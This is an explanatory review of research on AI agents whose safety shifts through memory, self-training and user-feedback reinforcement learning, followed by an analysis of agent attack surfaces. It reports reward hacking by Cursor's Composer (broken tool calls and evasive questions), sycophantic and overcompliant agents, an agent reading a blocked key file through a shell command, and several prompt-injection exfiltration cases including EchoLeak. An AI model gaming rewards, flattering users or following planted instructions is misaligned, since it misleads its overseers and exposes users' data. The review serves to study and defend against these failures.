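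Six extra tasks out of 100 could be chance on their own, but results got worse in all 21 comparisons, which is harder to dismiss. On BrowserART, the choice of model still matters more than memory does, since Claude with memory was safer than any of the other six models without it.

With ReasoningBank, the researchers tracked the unsafe rate over time. It rose early and stayed above its starting level for every model. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on Agent-SafetyBench went from about 52% to just over 55%. That is roughly 20 more unsafe results out of 657, so it is better evidence that safety didn't recover than that it kept getting worse.

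*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) also notes that a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable if the stream of tasks changes, because unsafe behaviour can then increase in agents with or without memory. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by repeating the same safety tests at each check.

### Why useful notes make agents less careful

Prompt length alone does not seem to explain why agents with memory behave less safely. Zhao and colleagues removed the notes and had GPT-4o pad the agent's instructions until the prompt was as long as it had been with them. GPT-4o's unsafe rate on BrowserART was 37% without memory, 51% with ReasoningBank notes and 38% with padding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. On the household tests, padding made Claude slightly safer than it was without memory.

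Length is therefore not the main cause. The researchers did not try notes about unrelated subjects, so it is unclear whether notes on any subject would have this effect. But the number of notes retrieved does matter. In the household tests, agents that received seven or nine notes per step were consistently less safe than those that received one or the usual three.

Three annotators also reviewed cases where the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the notes either described a normally safe action that was dangerous in that setting, such as lighting something, or gave a generic procedure that the agent applied to a task it should have refused. Zhao and colleagues call this an execution bias. Because the notes came from tasks worth doing, they contain plenty of advice on how to proceed but none on when to stop.

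The remaining cases are less worrying. The notes only helped the agent format its plan correctly, so harmful plans that would previously have failed now worked. The agent had become more competent, and its earlier safety score was partly due to its mistakes. These cases made up at most 17% of the changed cases on BrowserART but between 18% and 39% in the household tests, depending on the model.

### What happens when agents remember refusing

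Agents in real use also receive harmful requests and may store notes about them. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by adding notes from 50 harmful tasks to the agent's memory. When the notes recorded only the agent complying, it became steadily less safe. When the notes recorded refusals, with or without cases of compliance, most of this decline disappeared.

However, agents that remembered refusals also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had started to refuse some of them. In the household tests, results for agents with a mixture of both kinds of note were intermediate. These agents did more harm than those with refusals alone, but also more useful work.

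The researchers chose these mixtures by hand. A deployed agent's mixture would depend on how it already behaves, so an agent that rarely refuses would collect few refusals to learn from. This could make a weak model's problem worse over time, though the experiment didn't test that.

### A coding agent that stopped refusing

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a much larger effect in one coding agent. *Your Agent May Misevolve* uses "misevolution" to mean unintended harmful change in an agent that improves itself through its memory, tools, workflow or weights. The coding agent used the model Qwen3-Coder-480B and worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds, summarising its strategies as it went. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs.

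The agent refused 99.4% of these requests before the three rounds and 54.4% afterwards. The share for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases afterwards, it neither refused nor succeeded. Quoting only the 45-point fall in refusals would therefore overstate the damage, though successful harm still rose by 20 points. This result covers one model and one memory design, and Zhao and colleagues' smaller changes are probably more typical.

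### Shortcuts that earned good ratings

An agent's memory can also mislead it about what its users want. Suppose a customer service agent gives a refund and receives five stars, then refuses one and receives two. If it stores both ratings, it may learn to give refunds, because it can see the ratings but not whether it solved the customer's problem, which is what the company wanted.

Shao and colleagues built 40 cases of this kind in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gives the model a set of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request. None of the seven models did anything unsafe without the memories, but with the memories they took the shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths because its memories showed that reassurance had worked before.

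The researchers wrote these histories themselves, and real records would be messier, with good ratings for careful answers too. So they also let a service agent build its own history over 100 simulated conversations. It behaved well until about the 60th, when its performance on the test questions collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before this and received a high rating. Each check used only ten test questions, so the exact shape of the collapse isn't reliable, but the sequence shows how an agent can turn a single well-rated mistake into a policy.

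Several of the same researchers repeated the 40-case experiment on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). In customer service, memory raised GPT-5.2's unsafe rate from 0% to 100%, and nine other models reached 90% or 100%. Results also varied by field, and GPT-5.2 stayed at 0% in finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four fields, so a model can read the same misleading history without copying it.

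These percentages come from about ten cases per field, judged by a language model. The sales results are especially hard to interpret because 10 of the 11 models already scored between 40% and 80% without memory. The original study found no unsafe answers without memory, so either the newer models are pushier in sales or the two studies judged the cases differently.

Feedback also seems to make the problem grow. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested agents over three rounds, starting with misleading memories already in the store. Without feedback, the average unsafe rate changed little, at 75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1%. With biased user feedback, it rose from 71.6% to 84.9% and then 87.8%.

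### Tools and workflows that agents build for themselves

Some agents store working code as well as advice. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task that called for a new tool, then a similar task in which security or privacy mattered. Across eight models and 25 cases, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Sometimes the tool was flawed from the start, and sometimes the agent skipped a check when reusing a sound tool. One agent wrote a tool to strip names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, where the remaining ages and postcodes could still identify patients.

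The newer models in Liu and colleagues' study did somewhat better, with unsafe rates from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had copied none of the shortcuts, but its unsafe rate was still 40%, so resistance to one kind of bad lesson evidently doesn't carry over to the other.

Agents can also make tools from public code, where the danger comes from whoever wrote the code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects and tested whether six models would turn them into tools. The model that refused most often did so only 7% of the time.

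The workflow experiment is perhaps the strangest, because the change that caused the problem seems harmless. An automatic optimiser spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps of a coding system to improve its score on ordinary programming problems. In the winning design, the system wrote three independent drafts and combined them into one answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

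Shao and colleagues found that the final step tended to select the most detailed draft, which was often the most harmful. If each draft independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the system refused only when all three drafts were refusals, the refusal rate would be $0.363^3$, or 4.8%. Drafts of the same request are unlikely to be that independent, so this can't be the full explanation, but it shows how a step meant to improve quality can unintentionally remove most refusals.

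The same paper found that safety also declined when models trained on data they had generated themselves, which changes the weights.

### A case in which agents became safer

Accumulated material doesn't always make agents less safe. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent's basic instructions in a file the agent can edit. The researchers then gave four models the file that one agent had rewritten and tested them on 30 web pages containing hidden hostile instructions.

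All four models did at least slightly better with the rewritten file. Qwen3-32B fell for 10 of the pages instead of 16, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for four instead of seven. This is probably because 34 of the 100 most popular posts on the site the agents had been reading were about safety. The evidence covers only one file from an unusually security-minded forum, but it fits the finding on remembered refusals. An agent can become more or less careful depending on what it stores.

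### Personal memory in chat assistants

When a chat assistant remembers facts about a person, the main concern is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy.

The most realistic evidence comes from Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice with and without a memory profile based on a student's chats, and a language model judged whether the advice was too agreeable. Adding a profile increased overly agreeable advice by a reported 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either profiles or full chats, so memory doesn't necessarily make an assistant more agreeable.

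Memory can also change answers to questions that have a correct answer. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then tested whether the mistake affected a later answer. They compared three commercial memory services with giving the model the whole earlier conversation. On moral questions with a widely agreed answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one 1.6% of the time with the full conversation and 40.2% of the time with the memory service Mem0. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these questions fell from 89.7% to 55.7%, barely better than guessing between two options. On science and medical questions, it fell only from 87.9% to 85.7%.

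The difference lies mostly in what the services save when they condense a conversation. They tend to record what the user said and drop the assistant's correction, so the next session begins with the misconception and no sign that anyone disputed it. Two further results support this explanation. Mem0 did almost equally badly whether the assistant had supported or criticised the user's belief, but the switching rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user openly admitted the mistake. The rate also fell, from 41% to 13%, when the researchers replaced Mem0's snippets with a summary of both sides of the conversation.

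Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven memory systems in *MemSyco-Bench* and found a larger effect on plain facts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of factual questions correctly without memory and between 56% and 63% with it, while its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 18.7% to between 32% and 43%. Giving the model the full conversation instead of a memory system was nearly as harmful, reducing accuracy to 61.7%. This seems to conflict with Bensal and colleagues' result. The difference may be because the simulated assistants in Bensal and colleagues' study often corrected the user, so the full conversation contained the correction as well as the mistake.

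With the small model Qwen3-8B, about 61% of the errors in three of the systems came after the software had found the relevant memory, so better search alone wouldn't solve the problem. Changed preferences were particularly difficult. One system retrieved both the old and new preferences in almost every case, yet the model answered correctly only 24% of the time.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming figures. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for letting irrelevant memories into an answer and about 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best, at 4% and 59%. These rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see a problem, because *PersistBench* used a search procedure to find cases that made models fail. It also ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was bad. A model with an independent 20% chance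 of a bad answer on each run would therefore have a 49% failure rate.

Irrelevant memories can spoil an answer even when no belief is involved. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. The assistant finds the stored preference and recommends fast tracks. *OP-Bench* (2026), which has 1,700 test cases, found that such overuse of memories is widespread among systems with memory.

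Accumulated memory may also affect what users believe. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), small language models simulated users who asked a larger model about facts they didn't know. The simulated users were on average 10.5% less accurate afterwards when the larger model could draw on a personal history than when it couldn't. Real people might check the answers more or less than simulated users do.

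Memory also brings benefits through the same mechanism. When the user's stored belief was correct, Mem0 corrected 87% of the wrong answers to Bensal and colleagues' moral questions, compared with 72% for the full conversation. PersistBench includes 100 cases in which the assistant needs its memories to answer well, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2% of them. Yet it failed 87.5% of the sycophancy cases, so an assistant can be very good at using its memories and still judge poorly when to leave them out.

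The studies by Jain, Bensal, Xiang and Pulipaka and their colleagues all used memories the researchers had built themselves or services from outside companies, so their figures don't directly measure the memory features in ChatGPT or Claude. Those products can rewrite old entries, as in OpenAI's example of the trip to Singapore. If the rewriting is correct, it might prevent the confusion between old and new preferences. But it wouldn't necessarily help with a mistaken belief that the user still holds.

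## What happens when the model's weights are updated from use?

Unlike a note in a memory store, which changes a model's input, training on people's reactions changes the model's weights. It can therefore affect how the model responds to anything, including requests unrelated to those reactions.

### From a reaction to new weights

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company uses reinforcement learning to update the models in ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training software scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

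A simple textbook version of one update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $r$ for its reward. The baseline $b$ is the average reward for comparable responses, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes $y$ more likely. The weights move in that direction if the reward is above average and in the opposite direction if it is below. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, the update makes flattery more likely, even if no one at the company wanted that.

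Nothing in this formula preserves what the model could already do. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ be the directions that reduce errors on the new task and an old task. A small step along $g_{\text{new}}$ reduces the error on the old task by about $\eta\, g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}$. When the two directions conflict, this product is negative and performance on the old task gets worse. Training on examples of the old task would push the weights back, but if the new data contains none, the damage can build up into catastrophic forgetting.

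A model can lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests in the same way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that later learning changes the same weights that store safety training, and nothing protects that training from the changes. Ordinary coding tasks include few harmful requests, so a model learning from them gets little practice at refusing.

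Experience replay and gradient alignment are partial remedies. Replay mixes old examples into the new data, and gradient alignment favours updates for which the product above is positive. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* reports that both let models in the Llama family learn new languages, with 100 billion tokens of text in each, without forgetting. The test was large, but it covered languages rather than refusals, and replay can only protect behaviour that the developer remembers to include. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, explores whether a model that can infer its task from context might be able to make more targeted changes to its weights.

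### A new checkpoint every five hours

The clearest deployed case is Composer, Cursor's coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how it is updated. Software in the user's editor records how people respond to the model's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, turns the responses into rewards and calculates how to adjust all the weights. It then runs tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys the new checkpoint if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

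Cursor trains on feedback from real users because they are the hardest part of a programming task to simulate, whereas a company can faithfully copy a programmer's computer. It collects feedback and updates the model quickly because feedback is most useful when it concerns the model being updated. Data from an older checkpoint contains answers that the current one might no longer give. Even fresh feedback is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to see any progress.

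Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users in A/B tests. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error. The first two metrics are close to what the training rewards, so their improvement is better evidence that the loop works as designed than that the code is better in other respects. None of the three metrics covers security or the refusal of harmful requests.

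These figures are for an older model. Cursor trained a later version, Composer 2.5, with written hints aimed at particular mistakes, and it is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. Usage data also goes into ordinary training before release. For example, Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 partly on trillions of tokens of developers' interactions with agents.

At the fastest pace, a two-week outside evaluation would span

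$$\frac{14 \times 24}{5} \approx 67$$

checkpoints. If the evaluators tested the version that was live on the first day, their report would describe a model about 67 updates old. Small losses could also add up over that period. Suppose each update lowered the share of harmful requests the model refuses by 0.1 percentage points. A comparison with the previous checkpoint would almost certainly miss this, but 67 such updates would lower it by 6.7 points. There is no evidence that this happened to Composer.

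Although the loop is fast, it still retrains one shared model. A single developer who prefers pnpm to npm contributes a tiny part of a batch and will probably notice no change, but a reaction shared by thousands of developers can change the model for everyone. A model that learned separately for each user would adapt more closely to each of them, but there would be as many versions as users, and Cursor could not run its tests on every one. As a compromise, the company is exploring versions for particular organisations or types of work.

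### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

In the first, the training software threw away any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. The formula above can produce this behavior without any plan, although Jackson and colleagues call it deliberate. Each failed attempt made similar attempts less likely, and therefore everything else, including broken calls, slightly more likely. Nothing made broken calls less likely, because the software never trained the model on them. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

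In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It therefore began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never began to favour editing again, so the rate of edits would have kept falling sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

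Jackson and colleagues argue that such gaming is harder to get away with when the users are real. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, so each attempt to cheat them is in effect a bug report. This is fair for gaming that gets in people's way, but a chart of edit rates revealed the clarifying questions, not user complaints. Users cannot report a security flaw they have not noticed, and they have little reason to complain about behaviour they enjoy.

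### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update combined several changes, one of which added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

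OpenAI's tests before release did not catch this. Scores on its standard test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but they did not identify it as sycophancy, and none of the release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the scores and A/B results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from early use. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

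In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That is plausible, since a flattering answer can get a thumbs-up straight away even if the advice turns out badly a month later. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the shift came from the ratings.

Real use exposed the problem, as Cursor's argument would predict, but only after everyone had the new model. OpenAI spent two days watching early signals before it acted. At Composer's fastest pace, nine or ten more checkpoints could have been released in that time, each trained on user reactions to the one before. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good.

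### A rewarded habit that spread

A reward can also change behaviour in situations where nobody applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless but well-measured example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and later models used it even more. Nerdy, a personality that users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

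The cause was a reward used in training, not feedback from users. OpenAI had trained the model to adopt the Nerdy personality using a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, their use rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality.

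Some of the model's own answers then became training examples, which reinforced its habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

Training a model to give bad answers on one subject can also make it give harmful answers on others. In another experiment, OpenAI trained a safe model to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model's first suggestion was to rob a bank. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI chose the bad training data on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary use would produce the effect. But a developer who tests a model only on the subject it was trained on may miss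 the most serious change.

### Losing refusals without any harmful data

Shao and colleagues also studied models that train themselves. In the Absolute Zero method, a model uses no outside data. It invents coding puzzles, tries to solve them and learns from the results, which a Python program checks. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to three sets of harmful requests, and the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused, before and after self-training.

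| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | Not tested |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | Not tested |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

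All 14 results got worse. The largest change was on requests for malicious code, where the smaller Coder model went from refusing 50 of 160 to refusing one. Refusals fell less on HarmBench, by between 18 and 31 of its 400 requests.

The researchers also ran self-training on the two smaller models for 200 steps and measured safety on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, whereas it had collapsed suddenly in the service agent that learned from its ratings. The published curves are smoothed, so they show the trend better than the result at any single step. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could miss a gradual decline.

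Another agent, SEAgent, operates a computer and chooses its practice tasks based on its recent failures. After it trained this way, the share of risky tasks in which it did something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On tasks involving phishing websites, it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. Before training, the agent refused to put a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it started making the video. However, it became safer on tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

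Extra safety training raised the smaller base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering 3.25 of the 4.5 points it had lost.

These models are small by current standards, and base models have not been through the usual safety training, so they had fewer learned refusals to lose. Puzzles that a model invents for itself also differ from feedback from real users. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much safety Composer might lose, but they show that training data can weaken refusals even when none of it is harmful.

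### Models that learn while they answer

Composer's weights change between versions, whereas test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it handles a request. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay, explains how Google's Titans and Nested Learning designs do this.

In Titans, the model produces a key for each piece of text, which works like a label, and a value to store under it. The small memory network beside the model, $M$, tries to produce the value $v$ from the key $k$, and its error is

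$$\ell = \lVert M(k) - v \rVert^2.$$

A large error means that the text was surprising. The network changes its weights to reduce the error, so it learns most from surprising text. It also gradually forgets older material, at a rate that depends on the text. After extra training for the task, Titans was more than 90% accurate at combining facts scattered across a million tokens. The largest version had 760 million weights.

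In Nested Learning, the fast-changing layers can learn new material while the slow-changing ones retain it. In one test, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that learned only from its context window largely lost the first language after learning the second. A model with memory that updated at three speeds did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language. Google's researchers trained only small models from scratch, but also adapted an existing Llama model with about 8 billion weights.

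Cost is a serious obstacle to wider use. Companies normally save money by running many people's requests through the same weights at once, which is difficult if each person has different weights. They could discard the changes after each session, but then the system would forget everything between sessions.

According to the essay, no frontier model could learn in its weights this way when the essay was published. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned that the company could build Titans into a future Gemini model. No frontier laboratory appears to have announced such a product by December 2026, although laboratories keep many details of their systems private.

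### Will written notes be enough?

Whether lasting weight updates will become common depends partly on whether systems need them. One argument that they don't is that written memory already works. Context windows now hold a million tokens or more, search tools can find the right note, and agents are getting better at managing what they keep. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this approach to aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings. A company can also give notes to its next model, whereas changes to one model's weights don't carry over to another.

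The opposing argument is that notes only help a model use abilities it already has. A person who reads a thorough chess manual still plays worse than someone who has practised for years. If some jobs depend on skills that nobody can write down, a system would have to change its weights to learn them. The essay favours this view and predicts that techniques for updating weights from use will reach frontier models soon. The first uses would probably be updates that many people share, or custom models trained on one company's code and messages.

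The language experiment supports the case for weight updates, but it used small models, and a much larger model might learn both languages from its context window. A better test would give the same frontier model months of experience in an unfamiliar job, once as notes and once as weight updates, and compare the results. No one has done this yet, so both positions are still predictions.

### Could a system's goals change?

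The changes measured so far are in habits, skills and refusals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that learning during use could also change a system's goals, and describes three ways this might happen.

The first comes from the incentives of the job. A developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but after release the system learns from whatever its work rewards. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and people in sales may get better at manipulation. An agent that learned from similar rewards might change in the same ways.

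The second is reflection. An agent whose instructions to be helpful and to be honest conflict might conclude that helpfulness should always come first. Today that conclusion normally disappears with the conversation, but an agent with lasting memory could store it and apply it to everything it did afterwards. The essay draws on Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The result might be an improvement, but it would be hard to predict.

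Third, if many copies of an agent share a memory store or a set of weights, a goal that one copy acquires can spread to the rest. A goal that includes influencing other copies would be especially likely to spread. In the closest observed cases, the spread still depends on people, such as users who post prompts that recreate a particular chatbot personality in other chats.

The evidence is strongest for the first of these. Composer's broken tool calls and GPT-4o's flattery both came from rewards that did not match what the developers wanted. But neither case shows a system forming a goal that it pursues across many situations, which is more than a tendency to flatter. Reflection is the most disputed. An agent may need to question its methods but not the purpose of its work, and according to the essay, several researchers disagree with its view that reflection on goals would trigger value systematization.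 Training that gives a model a stable character might also hold up under later learning.

When an agent learns through changes to its weights, a developer may discover those changes only from what the agent does, whereas a person or another program can find and delete a written rule. A drawback of text is that an agent can copy a file of notes far more easily than a full set of weights.

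## How does each added tool or data source widen the attack surface?

Few of the failures described so far involved an attacker. To misuse an agent, an outsider needs a way to influence it, and to steal data, they also need a way to get the data out. A system's attack surface is the full set of these ways in and out, and most new tools add to it. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, compare agents on seven aspects of their design, including how much they rely on outside data, how sensitive the data they can access is, and what actions they can take. They describe a general trade-off in which a more flexible agent gives attackers more ways in.

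### From a plain chatbot to an agent that sends email

Suppose a travel company starts with a plain chatbot for its staff and gives it one new ability at a time.

At first the chatbot has no tools, and the model receives only what an employee types or pastes. Kim and colleagues count one route of attack on such a system, from the user's input to the model's output. A stranger's text reaches the model only if an employee pastes it in, for example from a complaint, and the usual harm is a bad answer. But if the chat window automatically loads images from the web, it contacts other computers, and data can leave that way even though the model has no tools.

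If an agent can browse the web, anyone who can publish a web page may get text into its prompt. A page about visa rules could change the advice a customer receives. Browsing can also leak the conversation, because the address the agent requests reaches the site's owner and can contain text from it.

Next the company connects a shared drive with contracts and passport scans. If only staff can write to the drive, outsiders gain no new way in, though an attacker who already has one can steal much more. But most shared drives hold some files that outsiders wrote, such as suppliers' brochures. The software developer Simon Willison describes an example on his blog (*30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). In September 2025, Abi Raghuram showed that a PDF with hidden text could make the agent in Notion, a workplace app, read a list of clients and send it out through the web search tool.

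Access to the bookings database lets the agent read every customer's records, and write permission lets it change or delete them. Outsiders also write to company databases when they fill in forms. In 2025, the security firm Noma planted instructions for Salesforce's agent in the form that potential customers use to contact a company. When an employee later asked the agent about the contact from that form, it leaked other contacts' details to the researchers' server. Salesforce has fixed the flaw.

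Planted text can cause harm without containing an instruction. Kim and colleagues have a separate category for false data, such as a wrong value in a payment, that an agent then uses in a sensitive operation. A filter that looks for instructions would miss this data.

A connector to an outside service, such as a hotel booking site, lets one more company influence the agent. That company controls its tools' descriptions, code and results. Anything the agent sends through the connector can leak, and a misleading result can cause the model to send other information from its context window too.

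Code execution is a bigger step because an agent that runs commands can do almost anything its computer account can do. It may therefore be able to get around limits on its other tools. In a November 2025 demonstration on Google's coding tool Antigravity, the file-reading tools were blocked from opening a file of access keys, so the agent set out to print it with a shell command instead. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon's coding agent that could let attackers extract sensitive data by planting content in a project. The user first had to open the project and message the agent.

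Finally, the company lets the agent send email. An outsider who misleads the agent can now deceive customers in the company's name, and nobody can recall a message that a customer has read. Limiting the recipients helps less than it seems to, because even an email to the agent's own user can leak data. In May 2026, a demonstration on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork exploited the agent's ability to email its user without approval. When the user opened such a message, images in it could load from an outside server and reveal links to the user's files.

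### Why the combination matters more than any one tool

An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

The danger follows from the fact that a model reads instructions and data as one stream. Suppose an employee asks the agent to summarise a supplier's web page:

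1. An instruction on the page leads the model to produce a tool call.
2. The software carries out the call with the employee's permissions, because it has no way to tell whose words prompted it.
3. If the call opens a private file, the file's contents join the same stream.
4. The next call can put those contents into a message or a web address.

An attacker can steal data through an agent that reads text from outsiders, has access to private data, and can send information out. The agent has permission for every step. If outsiders can't get text into the prompt, they can't start the theft. Without private data there is little to take, and if the agent can't send information out, the attacker may mislead it but receives nothing. A company that reviews its tools one by one could reasonably approve all three abilities and still be exposed.

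In Willison's example, a single connector, GitHub's official MCP server, had all three. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, and private code repositories. It could also open pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, in a way that exposed the private material.

Companies have promptly fixed almost all the flaws of this kind in Willison's collection, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That works for a product whose maker controls every part. But MCP encourages people to mix tools from different makers, and no maker can fix a combination a user has put together.

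Willison's account is about data theft, which requires all three abilities, but an attack that does other damage may require only two. An attacker who wants the travel agent to cancel bookings or make a payment doesn't have to get any data out, so it is enough that the agent reads untrusted content and can take one consequential action.

### Counting the paths

Suppose the travel company's agent reads three sources that outsiders can write to: web pages, suppliers' files and the contact form. It can also take four consequential actions: change a booking, issue a refund, run a command and post on the company's website. Text from any source might trigger any action, so there are $3 \times 4 = 12$ possible paths.

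Email adds both a source and an action, because the agent reads it and sends it. The total becomes

$$(3 + 1) \times (4 + 1) = 20.$$

Adding one email tool increased the company's number of paths by two thirds. Of the eight new paths, three run from the old sources to outgoing email, four run from incoming email to the old actions, and one runs from incoming email to outgoing email.

The number of paths does not measure risk. A refund limited to £20 is far less dangerous than an unrestricted command, and some paths may fail every time because a person has to approve the action. The total also depends on how actions are grouped. If the company merged refunds and booking changes into one tool and counted it as one action, there would be fewer paths but the same danger. The count also leaves out indirect paths. For example, if an agent can edit a shared document and read it again later, its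 first action can plant the text that leads to the second.

Ten tools that each read outside text and take one consequential action make 100 paths from text to action. Because the number of paths grows with the square of the number of tools, a review that takes time in proportion to the number of tools will fall behind.

### From hidden web text to EchoLeak

Willison and others coined the term "prompt injection" in the summer of 2022, when the usual concern was a user attacking a chatbot directly. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form in 2023. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Greshake's team showed that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its system's rules. Demonstrations against commercial products followed quickly. Willison lists attacks on ChatGPT and Google Bard in 2023, and on Slack, Amazon Q and xAI's Grok in 2024.

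EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email, files and chats. The security company Aim found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. In the demonstration, an outsider emailed an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Instructions in the email made Copilot put sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

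The attack got past all of Microsoft's safeguards against this. A classifier for injected instructions missed the email because it resembled ordinary business correspondence. A filter for outside links missed one written in an unusual format. A list of approved destinations didn't help either, because it included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

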